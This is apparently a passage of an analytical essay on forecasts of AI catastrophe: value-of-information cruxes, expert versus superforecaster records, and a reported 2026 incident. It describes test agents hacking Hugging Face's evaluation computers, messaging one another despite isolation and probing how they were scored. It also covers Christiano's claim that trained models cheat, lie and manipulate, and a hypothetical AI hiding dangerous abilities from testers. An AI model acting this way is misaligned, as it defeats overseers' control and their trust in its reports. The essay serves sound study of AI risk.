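Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would lower this to 6.2% (one passage has 6.1%). The risks with and without the event, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%, so if the event doesn't happen, the risk rises to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.8, or 29.7%. This person will most likely become slightly more worried, but has a one-in-five chance of becoming much less worried.

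The collaboration compared cruxes by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect their score to improve from learning a crux's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 25% chance has a penalty of 0.60 if it happens and 0.12 if it doesn't. The average penalty, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, is 0.244.

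| | Chance | Forecast of catastrophe | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 25% | 0.244 |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.101 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.264 |

Once the answer is known, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.232. The value of information is the reduction from the earlier penalty of 0.244, which is about 0.013 when calculated from unrounded figures. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove the whole 0.244, so resolving this crux is worth about 5% as much.

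The appendix to the study writes the same quantity in terms of how far each new forecast would be from the old one. If r is the risk now, and r₁ and r₀ are the risks with and without the event, then

value of information = P(event) × D(r₁, r) + P(no event) × D(r₀, r)

where D(q, r) = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)). This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, treats proportional changes in small probabilities as important. The organisers wanted that because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

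The 5% in the example is typical of the concerned group. For at least half of its members, the best question was worth at least 5.3% as much as an oracle. The corresponding figure for skeptics was 9.5%, but that doesn't mean they were easier to persuade, because an oracle is worth less to them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly sure of the answer, so an oracle is worth only about 0.0034 to them, roughly a seventieth of its value to someone who puts the risk at 25%.

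These calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is little evidence that they do. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. The forecasts were at least mostly consistent. The organisers dropped only 13 of 647 sets as incoherent or highly implausible.

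### The discoveries that would matter to each side

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The skeptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned group at 21% to 25%, depending partly on who answered.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Skeptics' risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
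| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| An AI, unasked, writes better AI-writing software and deploys it without permission | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | 30% |
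| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
| Researchers publish four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI | 14% | 65% | 0.15% | 21% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |

The groups were interested in different things. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median skeptic where they started. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution worked, which probably made it less impressive to skeptics. The skeptics cared more about whether anything would be able to kill everyone, since many of them thought that was the hardest part of causing extinction. (Both groups also gave weight to whether people they trusted would change their minds.)

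Four published examples of instrumental convergence would confirm the central theoretical claim in real systems, but they had no value of information for the median member of either group. This is surprising, given how much the groups argued about the claim. Ume, from the concerned group, thought such examples would be easy to produce. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, and thought more of them would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act independently. The groups seem to have disagreed about what would follow if an AI did seek resources, not about whether researchers could get one to do it.

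They cared more about a test of what AI could do outside the laboratory. METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023, assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that a leading AI system could make workable plans to copy itself, obtain resources, and resist being shut down "in the wild". The system would have to show all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation.

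This would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, or possibly less, since an appendix gives the median change among skeptics as 0.1% to 0.25%. Kim was the most responsive and would go from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that spread like a computer virus might pursue a hidden goal and be impossible to track down. Two skeptics would not change their forecasts.

Some skeptics distrusted the test. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to decide that an AI had technically met the conditions, and Ash could imagine an AI meeting them in an underwhelming way. The wording is broad enough that an AI might pass by renting servers from several companies and restarting any copy that went down, or by breaking into secure data centres, which would be far more alarming. James added that an AI could pass without harming anyone or being able to improve itself. Blake gave the test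 a 15% chance of a positive result, but would have given a far lower chance that an AI would do these things unprompted.

The concerned group's median forecast would stay at 25%, but only because its members disagreed about what the discovery would mean. Five would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, some of them because dangerous AI would seem closer. Others in the group would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

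Ume would go from 60% to 3%. Ume reasons that a misaligned AI clever enough to gain resources and evade shutdown would probably also be clever enough to hide these abilities from its testers, so an AI that openly displayed them would probably be safe. If Ume is right, we learn little from a failed demonstration, because a harmless AI and a very dangerous one could both fail it. But this assumes that AI will become good at hiding its abilities before it becomes good at gaining resources and evading shutdown. A system that improved unevenly might show dangerous abilities by mistake.

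Economic growth was even harder to interpret. The organisers asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher chance than every skeptic. But ten people across the two groups said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference.

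Vincent gave a 60% chance of catastrophe with this growth and 14% without it, because growth would be a sign of very powerful AI. Stella gave 1% with it and 20% without it. The question excluded output from AI that people did not control, so to Stella such growth would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. The concerned group found this question more informative than any of those due by 2030, and its value to the median participant was about 9% of an oracle's. But two people can both find an answer very informative and draw opposite conclusions from it.

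### Why agreeing on a test leaves most of the gap

It is inconsistent to expect new evidence to make you more worried on average. If you think the risk is 1% but expect to think it is 2% next year, you already have reason to think 1% is too low. You can expect to change your mind, but the possible increases and decreases in your estimate, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out.

One skeptic in the project initially put the risk at one in 100 million. They also thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Then, they wrote, "the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low". They raised it tenfold and, after further changes, ended at one in a million.

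The same rule limits how much a skeptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much they could expect each question to reduce the disagreement between each skeptic and each concerned participant. The question about the METR test was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs. They used Blake and Yael, who was in the concerned group, as the typical pair.

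| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators don't find them by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The study combines these into an estimate of about 22%. With that estimate, the average gap once the answer is known is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. That is a fall of about 4.6%, or 5.35% on the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement.

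The improvement comes entirely from the case in which evaluators don't find the abilities. Yael would be less worried after years without the expected danger, while Blake's view would hardly change. If evaluators did find them, the two would disagree more. Two people can therefore agree on a test, accept its result and still disagree almost as much as before.

The expected gap also depends on whose probabilities you use. With Yael's 31.5%, it is still 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect it to shrink. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably get the reassuring result. If they agreed on the chance of the event, the expected gap in percentage points would not shrink, as long as Yael remained more worried than Blake whether or not the event happened.

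A test can reduce disagreement more between people who disagree strongly about its result. Flint gave the same discovery a 1% chance and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Learning the result would be expected to remove about 23% of their disagreement, because at least one of them is likely to have been badly wrong about what AI can do by 2030. Their forecasts would still be far apart, at 1.3% and 35% if evaluators found the abilities, and 1.1% and 24% if they didn't.

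These numbers do not rule out a better crux. Each group had only 11 people, so many of the rankings could be due to chance. The participants did not say how they would react to several surprising events together, which could change their minds much more than any single one. The METR test would make more difference if skeptics thought it measured something dangerous, but better wording alone could not settle that.

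### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. METR published its own investigation in August, which found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated from one another. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

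The agents took control of computers that nobody had given them, apparently because this could help with a goal unrelated to power. This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. However, they were taking a hacking test, so it isn't surprising that they hacked something. The attack also doesn't show that they wanted to survive or would have fought people for control.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, discussed the attack in his Hinton Lectures later in the year. He had led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. He argued that the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not try to take over completely.

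Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual chance is much lower because people will be more careful, but he still considers it exceptionally high. His estimate can't be compared directly with the 2023 forecasts, because a takeover might leave most people alive.

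He also says he has no quantitative model for the risk and no reference class to compare it with. Much of his case instead rests on how AI systems already behave. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising this sometimes just teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If that pattern is general, it weakens the skeptics' arguments that people would easily catch a deceptive AI and that training on human data would give it human values. But cheating on a test is very different from trying to overthrow a government, and nobody has been able to measure how often one leads to the other.

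Christiano says that recent developments are roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. How much they should raise the estimated risk also depends on how likely they would be if no disaster were coming. If an attack like this had an 80% chance of happening before a takeover and a 40% chance of happening anyway, seeing one would only double the odds of a takeover. The skeptics' final median would rise from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 33%.

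People who expected such incidents should change their forecasts less than that. Anyone who thought an attack of this kind was nearly certain had already taken it into account. Skeptics who thought it very unlikely have more reason to reconsider, at least about how soon AI can do such things. But most of their forecasts would still be low even after a large proportional increase.

Blake had considered a similar possibility in April 2023, when a moderator asked about an AI that copied itself, gathered resources and avoided shutdown to complete an innocent task, such as booking a restaurant table. Blake said this would not make a huge difference to the forecast, partly because such behaviour already seemed plausible and partly because a limited accident might frighten people into preventing worse ones. Proof of serious harm in the physical world would move Blake's forecast "marginally", and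 harm that continued or grew would move it further, though not radically.

A skeptic who reasons this way could accept everything METR reported without changing their mind. The attack harmed computers, and people discovered it and had a reason to improve their defences. A concerned reader could answer that the agents were not supposed to be capable of the attack, and that more capable agents might be harder to discover. Both readings are reasonable for a single incident. Repeated incidents would be more useful evidence, especially if they continued after developers had tried to fix the problem, because the skeptics' forecasts depend heavily on people learning from early accidents.

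The attack does not clearly settle any of the 2023 questions by itself. The METR test requires evaluators to conclude that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown as well as gain resources. Another question requires an AI to cause at least 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, which is far more than taking over some computers.

The closest match is the question about whether developers would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Power-seeking here includes hacking and taking large amounts of computing power, as long as the AI acts autonomously. Someone would have to decide whether agents in a hacking test were acting autonomously, and whether stopping them counts as trying to disable the AI itself. If both answers are yes, the participants' 2023 forecasts imply a risk of 0.2% for the median skeptic and 30% for the median concerned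 participant.

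## Whose judgement to trust

By the usual measure, the typical member of each group in the 2023 collaboration would learn more from their own side changing its mind than from anything else that could happen by 2030, including a war between major powers or the arrival of an AI that could evade shutdown.

One question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, about 13 times the 2022 figure. The other was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. The table shows the median answers Rosenberg and colleagues collected. The last row shows the value of learning the answer to each question, as a share of the value of an oracle.

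| | Superforecasters become worried: skeptics | Superforecasters become worried: concerned | Researchers' estimates halve: skeptics | Researchers' estimates halve: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 5% | 30% | 3% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 1% | 28% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Share of an oracle's value | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0% | 2.43% |

The concerned group would pay some attention to superforecasters, but the median skeptic would ignore the alignment researchers. Of the nine skeptics who answered that question, seven would not change their forecast and two would become less worried. Gus said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and had not convinced him so far, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds. He said it would depend on their reasons.

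The zero makes the skeptics look more dismissive than they may be, because one question is about superforecasters becoming more worried and the other is about alignment researchers becoming less worried. If a researcher's estimate fell from 20% to 10%, it would still be a hundred times the median skeptic's, so a skeptic who had already rejected the 20% would have little reason to care. A skeptic might respond differently if a researcher known for optimism became alarmed.

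### Why people trust their own side

It can be reasonable to give more weight to people who think like you. If a friend usually reaches the same conclusions as you from the same evidence, and she changes her mind, she has probably seen something that would change yours too. You can move partway towards her new view before you find out what it was. Rosenberg and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is the more likely explanation for their result, though they can't rule out that people defer to their social group.

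The median skeptic's answers imply that a change of mind among superforecasters would have a likelihood ratio of about 10. For example, superforecasters might have a 50% chance of becoming worried if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Somebody who thinks alignment researchers' views follow the mood of their field, whatever the danger, would say the researchers are equally likely to be worried in both cases. The ratio would then be 1, and the researchers' opinions would provide no evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming.

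People also judge how reliable someone is partly by whether they agree with that person. Suppose you think there is a 0.1% chance that some danger is real, and a stranger tells you that it is. The stranger is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. Given your initial estimate, a good judge would call the danger real only about 10% of the time, while a bad judge would do so half the time. The stranger's claim should therefore lower your confidence that they are a good judge from 50% to 17%, and raise your estimate of the danger only to 0.23%. Someone who was already 75% sure of the danger should instead raise their confidence in the stranger from 50% to 58%.

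Neither person has made a mistake, but each now has more reason to listen to people who agree with them. If they go on like this, they may never find out that they trust the wrong people.

A group whose members take cues from each other can also be slow to react. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, so if each waited for the others to become worried, nobody would react first. The group can overreact too. If one respected forecaster raises an estimate and 20 others follow, a newcomer may count 21 opinions when there is only one piece of evidence.

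Riley, from the concerned group, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers' estimates halved, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion and would stay there either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they should expect the gap between them to grow from 30 percentage points to about 33. For typical pairs, none of the other questions would widen the disagreement as much as the one about the researchers' estimates.

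### Checking the forecasters' record

One way to decide whose judgement to trust is by track record, which people can check without already agreeing about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and on those superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the September 2025 accuracy study, reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. That is roughly the difference between a median performance and one slightly above it, and it could easily be due to chance.

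Superforecasters and experts differed in how accurately they forecast AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
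|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models would explain most of them. The real ratio is much lower, perhaps not far above the ratio from a single result.

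Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In all six of these examples, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

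Superforecasters and experts both have mixed records. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen.

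The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is a good reason to trust a group over a single brilliant forecaster, but it is less helpful for choosing between two groups. Pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't remove one that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI. The median of a mixed crowd also depends on how many people from each side the organisers invited.

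### What accuracy says about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who had forecast the first few years more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

The record therefore does not settle the argument, but it is only weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because it covers just 38 questions and one surprise about AI affected several of them. The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

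Forecasts of rare disasters are especially poor evidence about whose judgement to trust. The typical superforecaster gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, and the typical expert gave it 3%. If they gave those same chances to each of 38 independent disasters and none happened, the results would favor the superforecasters by less than 3 to 1, so anyone who already had a strong opinion about which group to trust could reasonably keep it.

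The surprises about AI progress bear more directly on some arguments for a low forecast. A skeptic who felt safe mainly because dangerous AI seemed a century away should be less confident now that AI has reached gold at the Olympiad years earlier than expected. However, the median skeptic in 2023 already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Faster progress suggests to that skeptic that this will happen sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will want to harm people or whether people will be able to stop it.

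### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new questions about AI every few months. One of its first results, in late 2025, concerned three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording.

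The difference matters because two people can give the same answer and mean very different things. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that the rest will judge progress to have been slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that the whole panel chooses that scenario.

The panel's 2026 questions about AGI also depend on what its members will say. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. AGI was defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panel does agree by 2100, the median expert expected it to do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

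So it now makes little difference which group you trust on the timing of AGI. But both could be underestimating how fast AI will progress, as they did in 2022. The institute wrote in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Who becomes an expert?

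Experts on a danger may be more worried than other people because they know more about it, or because worried people are more likely to become experts. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists think AI could well destroy humanity and the other 900 don't. If 30% of the worried ones go into AI safety and only 1% of the others do, the field will have 30 worried members and nine unworried ones. About 77% of the specialists will then be worried, although only 10% of computer scientists were worried to begin with.

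If the field recruits in this way, its consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar consensus could form whether or not the danger was real. But the specialists may still be right. Some of the original 100 may have been worried because they had noticed a good argument that the other 900 had missed. Similarly, people who become doctors probably cared about disease beforehand, and patients still benefit from listening to them.

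Experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for the danger from pandemics, as well as from AI. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the 2022 tournament to study engineered pandemics. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a genetically engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%. For germs that were not engineered, the figures were about 3.6% and 8.1%. Natural pandemics have a long history, so the experts' higher forecasts can't come only from how people reason about unprecedented technologies. The experts may have understood pandemics better, or people who worry about pandemics may be more likely to study them.

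Someone who expects AI to go well will be happier building it than someone who expects it to kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention this as a possible reason why AI researchers give lower estimates of the risk than they otherwise would. Career choice might therefore leave AI safety with people who are too worried and AI companies with people who are not worried enough.

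Forecasting tournaments also select for certain kinds of people. If most questions resolve with little change, the winners will include many people who are good at expecting little change. That is a real skill, and people who have it forecast better than most pundits. But if a tournament includes few major changes, we can't use its results to identify who would recognise one coming. The success of the no-change rule on the 2022 questions suggests that this is a serious limitation.

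### Are skeptics just unfamiliar with the subject?

Many people who build AI may not have studied AI safety, which is the usual complaint about generalists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

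Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and a third knew at most the name of the alignment problem itself. By comparison, everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, though 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning.

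Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Differences were larger on some narrower questions. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

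The data can't support Field's suggestion that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so worry could cause familiarity as easily as the reverse. The correlation between familiarity and worry also pools safety researchers with everyone else. Safety researchers know the terms and are far more worried, so including just a few of them would produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

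The sample also has problems. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, probably including many with strong opinions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The survey contained a better test of whether knowledge changes minds. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings had similar effects. People can learn only a little in a few minutes of reading, and only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to concern, a clear introduction from an eminent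 researcher might have had a larger effect.

Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The answers therefore also don't divide neatly into worried experts and dismissive ones. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

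### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, around 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections and also drew out the case for concern. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

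The mean answer rose from about 50% to 57%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the effect look larger because people could choose only from seven ranges. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
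| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to. Soares was also a co-author of the study. And the audience was unusual from the start. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a very similar question that didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies.

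Kestin and Soares calculated a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This is very strong evidence that the people who changed their answers tended to move up, but it isn't evidence about AI, since a persuasive skeptic might have produced an equally large ratio in the other direction.

The differences by familiarity don't fit Field's explanation very well. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject were no more worried than people who knew little, but afterwards those who knew less were more worried. This may be because people who were both unfamiliar and unworried had no reason to come. But it would also happen if newcomers respond strongly to whichever case they hear first, while people who have heard the arguments before have already taken them into account.

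Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the downward shift could easily be chance. The difference between the newcomers at Harvard and the 2023 skeptics is clearer. The skeptics' median forecast barely moved in eight weeks of debate, while the newcomers' forecasts rose by 12 points on average after about an hour. Some of this difference is because the skeptics had much lower forecasts and the organisers had chosen them for having good reasons for their views. But it suggests that persuading people who are new to a debate is weak evidence that an argument can withstand a well-prepared opponent.

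### What follows from trusting one group

Trusting the wrong group could have serious consequences, and Clancy worked out some of them for science. Scientific progress makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help terrorists design deadlier viruses. He asked whether a philanthropist who can speed up science should do so. He focused on biology because academic science still drives most progress there, whereas a few large companies drive progress in AI.

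Clancy treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the best available and thinks "the burden of proof is on others" to explain why those forecasts should not be the default. This is a sensible rule for choosing between the tournament and somebody's hunch, but it doesn't settle whether to use the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of death from the new biological dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high.

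If extinction is impossible, it doesn't matter whose judgement we trust. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To outweigh the benefits of faster science, the new dangers would have to kill about an extra 0.15% of the population every year, or about 12 million people at today's population. The tournament's forecasts are well below that.

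Once extinction is possible, whether to speed up science depends on how much the long-run future is worth. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, speeding up science is not worthwhile if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold would be vastly higher, at around 14,000 years if it is inversely proportional to the risk.

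A philanthropist who values the future at 1,000 years of current welfare would therefore fund faster science if they used the superforecasters' numbers, and refuse if they used the experts'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but giving the experts even a little weight can change the decision. With 90% of the weight on the superforecasters and 10% on the experts, the average estimate of the extinction risk is about 15 times the superforecasters' figure. The threshold then falls from 14,000 years to about 940, and the philanthropist should narrowly refuse.

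## Whether to give a probability at all

A philanthropist who averages two groups' forecasts assumes that the forecasts are informative. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI should play no part in public decisions because nobody has a sound method for making them.

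They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, but not to people making them as research or companies using them. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops companies from releasing AI models openly therefore owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. If somebody gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence.

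### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting past cases, working it out from a model, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well enough from past cases, though their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they count. Political events are harder, but Tetlock has argued that forecasters could still compare Greece leaving the euro with other failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. In their view, we can learn nothing from extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That claim is probably too strong, but people using different reference classes for AI do get estimates as far apart as 0.03%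 and 21%.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to how often larger ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when it will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but they aren't sure how much that is. Even if they predicted the date correctly, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the result. Carlsmith's six premises are laid out like a model, but he chose the probability of each one by judgement.

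The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might leave people alone and look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training helps forecasters use evidence well, but argue that it can't help much when there is so little evidence.

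### Could a good record make up for this?

Someone with an excellent track record might deserve trust even if they can't explain their forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two forecasters answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under logarithmic scoring, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better score.

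If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them more equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect this kind of exaggeration. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Organisers could therefore test for it, although no tournament has come close to asking enough questions about rare events. A better reason to doubt the record is that skill at estimating other rare events may not carry over to AI.

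Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules push forecasts upwards. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to guess high. They can expect the best score if they report the mean of the probabilities they think possible. If they think 10% and one in a million are equally likely to be right, they should say about 5%. This isn't really exaggeration, because they should also use 5% to decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

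Most of the other biases on their list would also make forecasts too high. They say they chose this emphasis deliberately, because people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. That is a reasonable way to assign the practical burden of proof, but the upward biases alone can't show that the forecasts are too high on balance.

### What they have said since

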